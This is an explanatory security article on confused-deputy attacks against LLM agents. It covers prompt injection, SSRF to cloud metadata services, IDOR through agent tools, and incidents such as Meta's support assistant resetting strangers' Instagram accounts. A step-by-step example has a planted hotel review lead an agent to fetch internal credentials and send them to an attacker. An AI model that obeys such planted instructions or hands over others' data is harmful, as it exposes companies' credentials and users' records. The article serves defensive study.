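# Confused-deputy attacks on LLM agents: internal hosts, cloud credentials and other users' data

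## The confused deputy, and how an agent becomes one

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority. Agents that run on a large language model (LLM) are prone to this because a company typically runs the agent on its own servers, with its own network connections and credentials, and then lets outsiders send it text. Suppose a software firm offers a support assistant that can open links. A customer pastes in a link and asks for a summary of the page. The link leads to an address that only machines inside the firm's cloud can reach. The assistant opens it and includes in its reply the temporary keys that its server uses to sign in to the firm's cloud account, so the customer gets the keys without having to steal a password.

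Engineers disagree about where to stop confused-deputy attacks. Some would train the model to refuse, while others would cut off the network route, check each request before it runs, or remove the agent's excess permissions. The original case, which is about fifty years old and doesn't involve AI, makes the dispute easier to follow.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy*, an October 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in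 SYSX named STAT. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

The company's billing information was also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system found the licence and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

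The operating system applied its rule correctly. The compiler opened BILL, which the user had no right to, and the compiler did have that right, though only as a by-product of needing STAT. Hardy considers making the compiler vet the file name and finds a problem with every version. Rejecting names in other directories would break a useful feature. Rejecting names in SYSX would sometimes block a person with legitimate access there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. Rejecting BILL would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever another appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence. An operator can likewise introduce a fault into a working agent by giving it a new permission.

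According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who had started it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this authority *ambient*, meaning that a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens for the right people. File access on Unix works this way, because a program names a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

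Ambient authority causes harm when combined with another feature of such systems, the separation of a resource's name from the right to use it. Anyone can name the file BILL, whether or not they have a right to it. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name, the compiler supplied the right, and the operating system combined the two even though they came from different parties. Miller and colleagues argue that when a system passes names and rights separately, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies.

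Tymshare first tried to fix this with a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the user's file with only the user's authority, and a request for BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system controlled access to more than files. The rules were already complicated. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen ANDs and ORs.

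Hardy came to favour a remedy called the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Under this scheme, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it when it writes statistics. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a second capability, for the output file. A user with no right to BILL has no capability for it to hand over, and supplying the file's name alone does not give the compiler access. Hardy reports that systems designed this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones that rely on access lists (tables of who may use what), because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He worked for the company that made one such system, KeyKOS, which is a reason for some caution about his engineering claims.

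The logical claim has held up better. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved that access lists and capabilities are fundamentally different, although many computer scientists had for years considered them two ways of writing down the same table. Miller and colleagues point out that a program using capabilities can still be confused if it holds many of them and tries each in turn until one works. The program has to keep each capability tied to the purpose it was given for, and there is serious doubt about whether a language model can do that.

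### The agent loop

By itself an LLM only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, the *runtime*, which holds the credentials and does the acting. For the support assistant, one turn goes like this:

1. The runtime assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, the customer's message, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions.
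2. The model reads the context and produces output. This may be a reply to the customer, or it may be a *tool call*, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here the tool fetches web pages and the argument is the customer's link.
3. The runtime executes the call. It opens a connection from its own server and retrieves whatever is at that address.
4. The runtime adds the result to the context.
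5. The model runs again on the longer context, and either makes another call or writes the reply.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise describes the application's code executing what the model requested. Some tools run on the model provider's machines instead of the developer's; Anthropic lists web search among these. Where a tool runs determines whose network the request comes from.

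This loop closely resembles Hardy's compiler. The model's output names a resource, such as a web address, a file or a customer number, and the runtime supplies the right to access it. The service receiving the request checks the runtime's permissions and finds them valid. At Tymshare, a user typed the resource's name into a field meant for file names, but in an agent the model composes it after reading everything in its context, so anyone who contributed text to that context may have influenced the name.

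Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the model's step into one line:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

The action *a* at step *t* is a sample from the model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory *M*. The model receives all three as text. The prompt comes from a logged-in user, but the record may include a web page written by a stranger, and nothing in the expression gives the prompt priority over the record.

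Step 4 is where instructions and data mix. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context flattening" for the way the runtime places untrusted web text in a single sequence with the developer's and the user's instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, in that text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine can never execute the text. LLMs have no such fix, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train models to give them less weight, but the model still only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

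### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* when the attacker types it to the model. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a service agent to ignore its developer and explain the company's confidential pricing algorithm. The customer has logged in properly, and an internal auditor might legitimately make the same request, but it conflicts with what the developer set the agent up to do.

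*Indirect* injection hides the instructions in content that the model reads while doing another task. David C describes a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. The user does not have to request the content, because many assistants fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation. Lan and colleagues planted their instructions in the page titles and descriptions that assistants fetch for these previews.

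Not every outside instruction is an attack. If a recipe on a website says to bake at 350°F, an agent helping to make dinner should follow it. Siu and colleagues therefore call something indirect injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires judging what serves the task, and they give no exact procedure for that.

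The opening case is a direct injection, because the customer typed the request. It also shows that an injection can look like an ordinary request, since the product's makers intended customers to ask the assistant to open links. The harm comes entirely from where the link leads.

### What the runtime can reach

A server's *egress*, the outbound network connections it can make, determines where a link can lead. Any agent that browses the web needs some egress. Lan and colleagues argue that evaluators should monitor it directly, because an agent's final reply can look harmless after its tool calls have already sent data away. In 480 runs on their testbed, a malicious page got the agent to leak sensitive information about 89% of the time, and checks on the agent's written output missed 95% of the successful attacks. The model was a small open one (qwen2.5:7b), and the researchers had placed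 the sensitive data directly in its context, so the 89% leak rate is little evidence of how a well-defended product would perform. The 95% miss rate is more informative, because a check that reads only the reply can't detect network traffic, whichever model is used.

*Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) means making a server send a request to a destination that the attacker cannot reach directly. The standard description, *CWE-918* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, is of a web server that receives an address from elsewhere and retrieves its contents without making sure that the request goes where it should. Targets include internal admin panels and cloud metadata endpoints. In the classic form, the attacker writes the address into a request. Lan and colleagues use the term LLM-mediated SSRF for attacks in which the model turns the attacker's prose into an address and a well-formed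 call, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the tool expects its arguments. MITRE lists one such case, in which a prompt injection in a framework for connecting LLMs to other software let an attacker make the service retrieve data from an arbitrary address.

How much an attacker gains from a successful request depends largely on the *execution role*, the cloud identity whose permissions the agent's code runs with. On Lambda, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running code on demand, the platform takes on this role automatically each time the code starts, according to AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role*. The role's permissions then apply to whatever the code does, whichever user it is acting for, which makes them a modern form of ambient authority.

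Code on an EC2 instance, one of Amazon's rented virtual servers, gets temporary credentials for its role from the *metadata service*, an address (169.254.169.254) that works only from inside the machine and also provides information about it. The credentials rotate automatically, and developers need not store permanent ones on the machine. But AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that the data is "not protected by authentication or cryptographic methods", and potentially any software on the machine can read it. Newer versions of the protocol require an extra step before returning the credentials. Being on the machine serves as proof of identity, which is reasonable as long as only the owner decides what requests the machine makes. If an agent on the machine has a fetch tool that accepts any address, whoever writes the text the agent reads can influence that decision.

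The keys also work outside the machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains how to use them that way for testing, and an attacker who has copied them from a chat window can do the same until they expire. The document also warns customers that services making web requests on their behalf could expose the credentials. Its examples are proxies, HTML validators and some XML processors, which, like an agent's fetch tool, retrieve an address that someone else supplied.

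Amazon's platform for hosting agents, Bedrock AgentCore, has a similar design. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that "any code or actor" inside the virtual machine can obtain the execution role's credentials by calling the metadata endpoint. It advises customers to give the role no more privilege than the users who can invoke it.

### The condition in symbols

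Siu and colleagues turn the idea into a test. They draw a graph of permissions, *R*, in which an arrow from one party to another means that the first may access or influence the second. When the agent takes an action that accesses some target, it is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

An agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own access to a resource to act for a user who lacks that access. For example, an employee logs in and asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no permission to read the human resources database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own privileges when it should have used the employee's. The employee has not forged an identity or disguised the request.

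The framework classes this case as a failure of "source authorization", but its formula for that property passes any instruction whose source has logged in, and the employee has. A separate clause, "data isolation", could catch the query because it requires an arrow from whoever originated a tool call's argument to the resource that receives it. This works only if the software traces the query back to the employee. If it attributes the query to the agent, which composed it, the arrow exists and the call looks legitimate. A database that receives only the agent's login can attribute the query only to the agent.

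An arrow in the graph can stand for a machine's position on the network instead of a password or key. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue's entry for confused deputies and the parent category of SSRF, describes an attacker who cannot contact a target and a product that can. The attacker sends the product a request, and the product forwards it to the target from a machine that the firewall lets through. If an internal admin panel has no login page because only staff are supposed to be able to reach it, every machine on that network has permission to use it, including the one that runs the agent.

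MITRE also concedes that the concept is hard to delimit, since one could argue that most vulnerabilities with an active attacker involve a program misusing authority it already has. The two-part test narrows the concept, but in one respect it is too narrow. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), engineer Nik Kale describes a case the test can miss. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF with instructions hidden in it, and in the same session the agent changes a customer's email address to one the attacker controls and triggers a password reset. Every credential is valid, and the user may well be entitled to change email addresses. If so, the first half of the test is not met, even though nobody with that right asked for the change.

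If "user" in the formula is replaced with "whoever wrote the instruction that caused the call", the PDF's author, who has no rights over the customer's account, satisfies it. The substitution also shows the limit of Amazon's advice about the execution role. If the role holds no more privilege than the users who invoke the agent, a malicious user gains nothing by asking, but a stranger whose text reaches the agent through a document has fewer rights than any user and could still gain whatever the role allows.

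## How an injected agent reaches metadata services and admin panels

An attacker can exploit an agent's position on a company network just by writing something the agent will later read, without having an account with the company. The example below is invented, but it follows the agent loop described earlier, and researchers have found most of its weak points in real software.

### A planted review

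A travel company runs an assistant on a rented Amazon server. One of the assistant's tools fetches any web address and returns the page's text. An attacker wants the server's cloud credentials.

1. The attacker posts a hotel review on a public travel site. Part of it is written for AI assistants, with instructions to open a certain internal address and pass on the contents. The travel site checks the post for spam and publishes it.
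2. A traveller signs in to the assistant and asks whether the hotel is quiet. The company's login system checks the traveller's password, which is correct.
3. The model produces a tool call for the hotel's page. The runtime checks that the tool exists and that the argument is a well-formed web address. It then fetches the page and adds the text, review included, to the context.
4. The model reads the review and produces another call, this time with the internal address as the argument. No software has examined the review. The only obstacle so far is the model's training to ignore such text.
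5. The runtime repeats its check from step 3. The internal address is well formed, so the runtime opens a connection to it from the company's server.
6. The company's firewall checks where connections start. It blocks those from the public internet, but this one starts inside.
7. The target answers. If it is the metadata service, and the server still accepts the older version of the protocol, the service checks only that the request came from that machine. It returns the name of the execution role, and a further request returns the role's temporary credentials. If the target is an admin panel with no login, it returns the page an employee would see.
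8. The runtime adds the response to the context without checking what is in it.
9. The model produces a call to a website that the attacker runs, with the credentials written into the address. The runtime finds this address well formed too. The firewall allows the connection, because a browsing tool has to reach unfamiliar sites. The attacker reads the credentials in the website's access log.
10. The model tells the traveller that the hotel is quiet.

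Every check worked as designed, but no component checked whether the person who wrote the instruction was allowed to contact the internal address.

Step 9 is necessary because the attacker is not part of the conversation. A dishonest customer who typed the request could read the credentials in the reply, but an attacker who plants it in a review needs another way to receive them. Lan and colleagues used this route in their testbed, with planted text that presented the outgoing request as a routine system requirement. Because their instructions were simple and undisguised, they regard their success rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the small model they tested, but a more capable model might ignore such crude instructions.

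### What the attack depends on

The attack needs four conditions to hold together, and it fails if any one of them is missing.

For the attack to work, attacker-written text has to reach the model, and the model has to act on it. Here the text arrived in a review, but an email or a shared file would do as well. Any single attempt may fail, but an attacker who can post hundreds of reviews needs only one to work.

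The agent must also have a tool that accepts a destination. Whether a tool does so depends on how its code uses the argument, not on what the developer named it, so developers may overlook the risk in a tool meant only to look up hotels by number in a fixed database. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), which tests this kind of attack experimentally, describes applications that expect an event number or a similar identifier from the model. If the attacker gets the model to supply a web address instead, the application may follow it.

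The third condition is that the machine executing the call has a network route to the target. According to *Otto Support*, a guide to these flaws by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, such a machine can often reach cloud metadata endpoints, admin panels, internal web services, separated parts of the network, and programs on the machine itself. This machine may not be the one that runs the agent. If the tool belongs to another company, the request starts on that company's network, so that company's systems are the ones exposed.

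Finally, the target has to accept a request's origin as proof of permission. An admin panel with its own login would have returned a login page in step 7, and the newer version of the metadata protocol would have rejected a plain fetch. This condition is easy to misjudge because the people who run an internal panel may not know that an agent is running on their network.

### Blind requests

Engineers call a forged request *blind* when the attacker cannot see the response. A blind request can't steal credentials from the metadata service, since the credentials are in the response, but it can still change something. If opening a certain address on an admin panel restarts a server or approves a refund, the attack succeeds without the attacker seeing the response. In the travel example, the attack would be complete at step 7, and a filter that searched outgoing traffic for stolen data would find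 nothing.

The GET request a browser sends to open a page is, by convention, only for reading. Well-built panels accept changes only through other types of request, so a fetch tool that can only send GET requests can do little to them. But internal tools do not always follow this convention, and some agent tools let the model choose the request type.

Blind requests can also let an attacker slowly map a network, even if the attacker learns only whether each connection succeeded or failed. Positive Technologies, a security company, describes a flaw in the MCP Registry. The registry is a directory for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. The flaw let anyone, without logging in, make the registry contact internal addresses to probe for services there.

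### What stolen credentials allow

The metadata service issues an access key, a secret key and a session token. A program uses them to sign its requests to Amazon, which checks the signature and expiry date, then looks up what the role may do. Copied keys also work outside the machine, so an attacker who steals them can send requests to Amazon without going through the agent or the company's firewall.

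Repairing the fetch tool does not cancel keys the attacker has already copied. Those keys work until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Until someone repairs the tool, the attacker can repeat the injection and collect new ones.

Stolen credentials for a role that can only write log entries are of little use to an attacker, but credentials for a role that can read a storage bucket expose everything in the bucket. According to Bishop Fox, an attacker can use a sufficiently privileged role to gain further permissions and move to other systems. The worst case is a role that can create users or issue new keys, because the attacker can then make permanent credentials before the temporary ones expire.

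Access to an admin page is less portable than stolen cloud credentials. The attacker gets a copy of one page and has to go back through the agent for each further page or action, and each attempt can fail.

### Tools that accept a destination

The simplest such tool is a URL fetcher. Microsoft offered one on a public MCP server for its Learn documentation site. The tool's description asked for the "URL of the Microsoft documentation page to read", which would steer a well-behaved model toward those pages, but Tenable, a security company, reported in a 2025 advisory that no code restricted the server to them. Anyone on the internet could submit a URL for any host, without logging in, and get the page back as formatted text.

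Browser tools also accept addresses, and they make many requests that the model never composed. A page can make the browser load images, run scripts and follow redirects (replies that send it to a different address). Most of these extra requests are blind, because browsers normally stop one site's scripts from reading another site's responses. If the browser is already signed in to an admin panel, the panel's login gives no protection.

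#### Document converters

Converters turn web pages and office files into text that a model can read, and many will download the document themselves. In January 2026 BlueRock, which sells security for agents, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to Markdown, a plain-text format. The Hacker News reported that the conversion tool accepted any address. On an Amazon server that had a role attached and used the older metadata protocol, a caller could ask the tool to convert the metadata service's response and receive the role's keys. The tool would also read files from the server's disk.

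Microsoft said the scenario created no significant risk for customers because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way its designers did not intend, according to a statement in Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*. This is a good answer for a developer who runs the converter on a personal laptop. The developer can already read those files, so the converter has no authority that its user lacks and there is no confused deputy. The answer is much weaker for a hosted agent that converts documents from strangers, because a planted instruction can supply the address while the user behaves normally.

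The server's documentation, which Socket reproduces, warns that the server has no authentication and runs with the privileges of whoever started it. It recommends accepting connections only from the same machine. Bishop Fox gives this as the recommended fix. It keeps outsiders from calling the server over the network, but an injected agent on the same machine is a permitted caller, so its requests still go through. Other local programs can also connect, and OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports that a malicious one could use the server to read private keys and cloud credentials.

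NVD's *CVE-2025-5276 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attack through the model on another converter, Markdownify. An attacker can craft a prompt that triggers the Markdownify server's conversion tools once the application hosting the model reads it. The tools then send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice and read the responses. GCVE (2025), another public database, lists versions before 1.0.0 as affected. On the day the record came out in May 2025, assessors gave the exploitation status as proof of concept, meaning that somebody had shown the attack works but they had recorded no use of it by criminals.

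#### Attachments by link

Chat applications often let users attach an image or document by link, and software has to download the file before the model can see it. Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, downloaded these files without checking that the link led to the public internet. Safety's *PyPI* (2026) lists images, audio, video and documents among the affected attachments.

The flaw mattered only in applications that accept message history from outside users. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) gives the library's own web chat interface as an example. In such applications, the user's browser sends the server the conversation so far, including attachments. An attacker could add a link to an internal address to that history, and the server would download whatever was there.

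This attack does not require the model to make a bad decision. The attacker writes the address and the library fetches it, so training the model to refuse would not have prevented the request. The model may matter afterwards, since an attacker who can chat with it might ask what the attachment contained.

The maintainers partly fixed the flaw in version 1.56.0, in February 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026), published in July, describes a remaining way to reach the metadata service in applications that had chosen to allow downloads from local addresses. The library was supposed to block the metadata service even for those applications.

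#### The MCP server flaws of October 2026

An MCP server often exists to contact other systems for an agent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had found SSRF in servers from five organisations. Each server built an outgoing request from a value the agent supplied and did not check where the request would end up.

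A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases meant that a crafted value in one part of a URL could redirect the tool's requests to internal systems. The software neither restricted redirects nor checked the IP address it was about to contact. The flaw's official severity score was 8.0 out of 10. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and credited Mohiuddin.

JPMorgan Chase had published a documentation search server with two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it was given. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the adaptation introduced the weakness. Mohiuddin rated the weakness medium severity, and the bank fixed it.

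The other three were Weaviate, a database company; DINUM, the French government's digital directorate; and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Weaviate's fix limited the relevant settings to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform had been fetching addresses that others supplied.

Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake. The October reports support him, and JPMorgan's is the most persuasive because its developers introduced the flaw into code that lacked it. But five successes don't show how common the mistake is, since he was looking for it and the rate depends on how many servers he examined. He also says that five US federal MCP servers have open findings, including one that handles Veterans Affairs claims. An open finding is a researcher's report that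 the owner has not yet resolved, not a confirmed breach.

The same researcher, writing as Syed (2026), attributes part of the problem to the MCP standard in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. In his view, the standard sets no binding security requirements. If he is right, each team has to remember to add the address check itself.

### The 36.7% figure

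According to The Hacker News, BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and concluded that over 36.7% were "likely exposed" to flaws similar to the one in MarkItDown, which it disclosed at the same time. Articles about MCP often state that 36.7% of servers are vulnerable to SSRF, based on this figure.

Later accounts dropped the qualification. CloudSEK, a security company, writes that BlueRock found 36.7% of servers vulnerable. Security Horror's anonymous blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) calls the servers potentially vulnerable, but its next sentence refers to over 2,500 vulnerable servers, which is simply 36.7% of 7,000.

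Neither The Hacker News nor Petri explains how BlueRock decided that a server was exposed. Petri says the servers shared "unbounded network fetch behavior", meaning they would fetch any address. If that is what BlueRock counted, the figure covers one of the four conditions, a tool that accepts a destination. A converter on a laptop that can reach nothing sensitive would count the same as one that can reach a payroll database.

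Tests of running servers have found a much lower rate. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026 and found SSRF on 29 (7%). Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimated from published source code that 3.1% to 8.6% of more than 19,000 MCP repositories contained an exploitable vulnerability of any kind. The three studies covered different groups of servers, so the lower figures don't refute BlueRock's, but they make it unwise to treat 36.7% as the share of servers that an attacker could actually exploit.

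Automated scanners' results vary widely depending on what they count as a risk. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) discusses a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, though its researchers considered that signal unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

### SSRF with no model to persuade

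Much of the SSRF in AI products is the ordinary kind, in which the attacker writes the address into a request and the model isn't involved. Zafran Security found such a flaw in Chainlit, a chatbot framework with 7.3 million downloads. An attacker could put an internal address into a request to update an element of the chat page, and the server would contact that address and store the response where the attacker could retrieve it. The attack worked with only one of the framework's database options. A second flaw let a logged-in user read any file that the service could read, including the settings where operators often keep API keys. According to The Hacker News, Zafran reported both flaws in November 2025 and Chainlit fixed them a month later.

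An MCP server can have the same problem. The most widely used one for Atlassian's workplace software took the destination of its requests from a header, a line of metadata sent with a web request. Bishop Fox notes that the flaw was outside the tools a model calls. An attacker on the same network could set the header directly and, by combining this with another flaw, run code on a developer's machine.

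The confirmed attacks were on MLflow, an open-source platform with more than 60 million monthly downloads that companies use to manage machine-learning models and deploy agents. Its server can send automatic notifications, called webhooks, to an address that a user registers, and has a function for testing them. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* explains that the default installation let anyone use webhooks without logging in, and that the test function returned the response to the caller. An attacker could therefore register the metadata service's address and read the keys in the test result.

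MLflow's developers had already added a defence against SSRF. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-64849*, the software checked the address the user entered but then followed redirects without checking where they led. Google's toolbox also lacked control over redirects, and Bishop Fox describes the same flaw in a plugin downloader in the agent software OpenClaw. An address check has to cover the machine the server finally contacts, which may not be the one in the original request.

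WatchTowr, a company that monitors exposed systems, saw attacks begin within hours of the flaw receiving its official number. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A watchTowr specialist told Cyber Daily that the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders try. Honeypots are good evidence that attackers were using the method and wanted cloud credentials, but they can't show how many real companies lost credentials, and SecurityWeek names no victim.

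### Evidence of attacks through a model

None of the cases above includes a confirmed theft in which planted text led a model to open an internal address. The experiments show that the method works under test conditions. The MarkItDown, Markdownify and October 2026 reports show that suitable tools exist in real software, some of it from large, well-funded organisations. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* states that its researchers had seen no exploitation of the Atlassian server before publication. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25580* lists the exploitation status of the Pydantic AI flaw as "none", but the assessors entered that only three days after disclosure.

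The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because these attacks are hard to recognise. In the travel example, the company's logs would show a signed-in traveller, a fetch tool working as intended and a satisfactory answer. An investigator who later found stolen keys in use would have to trace them to one sentence in a hotel review. MLflow attacks are much easier to recognise because they involve unusual requests to a known function.

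Attackers may also have had little need for prompt injection so far, since it can fail and they can get the same credentials from an open MLflow server every time. If that's right, injection will become more attractive as companies close the easier routes. Models may also resist injection well enough in practice that it isn't worth the effort. There isn't yet enough public evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

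The nearest real case involves Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and automated workflows, which it calls flows. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched an intruder run other users' flows and prompt them to reveal the API keys stored inside. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the intruder was after model-provider keys, cloud credentials and database secrets. But the intruder got in through a conventional mistake: Langflow accepted a flow's ID without checking that the sender owned the flow. The intruder also put far more effort into a separate flaw that allowed direct code execution, and Sysdig's researchers described the hijacked flows as an afterthought.

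## How an injected agent reaches other users' records

If one of an agent's tools looks up records by number, an attacker can exploit it much as the intruder exploited Langflow's flow IDs. The tool call goes to a service the agent is supposed to use, such as the company's order database, and the only thing wrong with it is that one argument is another customer's order number. A firewall can't help, because legitimate lookups use the same connection.

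### Changing a number in a request

The older web flaw is called *insecure direct object reference* (IDOR). An application takes an identifier from a user and opens the matching record without checking whether that user may see it. For example, a customer viewing invoice 1041 could change the number in the address bar to 1042 and see a stranger's invoice. Hardy's compiler similarly accepted file names from users without checking whether they were allowed to access those files.

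Several chatbot products have had this flaw in the web code around the model, and exploiting it does not involve the model. McHire is a recruitment chatbot that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. According to ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, a first-hand account, an IDOR (insecure direct object reference) in an internal part of the service let the people who found it open any applicant's contact details and chats. The administration page also accepted 123456 as both username and password. The account's title puts the exposure at 64 million job applications. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4400* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a milder case in a chatbot named Millie, where an outsider who already knew the ID of another user's private conversation could enter it to read the conversation.

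*As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, by the security company Praetorian, describes a chatbot whose developers had prepared for prompt injection by filtering incoming messages and telling the model to protect sensitive information. But each request also carried an account number, and the numbers ran in sequence. The testers tried 1 to 57 and obtained summaries of many other users' conversations, some with names. The chatbot refused direct requests for the history but complied when the testers presented the same request as an analysis. However, they could choose a victim only because the application trusted the account number.

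### Tools that never check the user

With an agent, the record's identifier appears in a tool call instead of the browser's address bar. When a customer mentions an order number, the model copies it into the tool call's arguments.

Whether an injected agent can reach other users' records depends on the credential its tool uses. Many tools sign in to a database with a *service credential*, a single login that belongs to the application and works for every customer's records. The database then can't identify the customer behind a request, so only the tool's own code can check that the requested record belongs to that customer.

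*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* retells a case that Sumit Shah published on Medium in November 2025. A shop's public chatbot accepted an order ID, passed it to a lookup function and returned the order's details. The database query selected the order by its ID alone, and the chatbot didn't ask customers to prove who they were. Every ID combined the same three letters with six digits, so there were at most a million, and nothing limited how many a visitor could try. At one a second, a script would try them all in under twelve days. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details, sometimes for several orders at once.

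The paper misleadingly labels the messages in this case as prompt injections. The one message it reproduces only asks for an order's contact information, which the order's real owner might also ask for. The model did what the shop had set it up to do, and the shop had given neither the model nor the lookup function a way to recognise the owner.

Developers may try to close such a gap by giving the model a rule. Quarkslab, a security company, tested this remedy with a deliberately weak medical assistant. The assistant had a tool that returned the medical history for any patient number it received. A patient called John Doe, patient number 1, could log in to ask about his diagnoses. The application checked his login before accepting his message, but the tool never compared his number with the one in the call. When the testers logged in as John Doe and asked for another patient's history by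 number, the assistant provided it.

The testers then added a sentence to the developer's instructions restricting the model to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But they got the records again by sending the assistant a web page that looked like a diabetes study and contained a hidden comment asking for patient 2's full history. The model was a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku, and a current model might well ignore such a crude comment. Better resistance to injection would not have changed the first result, however, because the original instructions didn't restrict which patients' records the model could retrieve.

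Quarkslab fixed the tool by adding a few lines that compare the requested patient number with the one stored in the login session. A shorter version removes the patient number parameter and takes the number from the session. After Quarkslab's fix, the hidden comment failed even with the original instructions.

Sometimes the model writes the whole database query rather than just supplying a record number. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a test of an unfinished version of a real company's chatbot, which the company had left open to the internet. The tester tried prompt injection for an hour without success. But the chatbot explained, when asked, that it turned questions into database queries, and it listed the tables it could use. When the tester asked for an entire customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large and offered the first 100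 rows, which held sensitive customer data.

The site had also logged the tester in automatically as an administrator, so the chatbot wasn't the only component that failed to check the user. The model had resisted every injection attempt, but this didn't protect customers, because it handed over their data on request.

### The Instagram takeovers

Quarkslab's repair needs a login session, which account recovery lacks because the person asking for help is locked out. In March 2026 Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be available to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Strangers could use the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney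 General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers posted a video of the method on Telegram. The attacker requested a password reset for the target's account, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the attacker could use to reset the password. The code verified only that the attacker could read mail at the new address, not that they owned the account.

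The missing check was a comparison of two email addresses. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, the company explained that its system did not properly verify that the address the requester gave matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unfamiliar address. Instead it sent a password reset link there. (The letter mentions a link where the video showed a code, but the failure is the same.)

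This was a confused-deputy attack in the strict sense, because the attacker lacked permission to reset the victim's password but Meta's recovery system had it.

The attackers took over the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and the accounts of the retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They posted pro-Iranian messages on some accounts and took others for their short usernames, which can be resold. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that hijackers could also access direct messages, dates of birth and linked accounts. Some victims told 404 Media that they had no way to contact a human about the problem.

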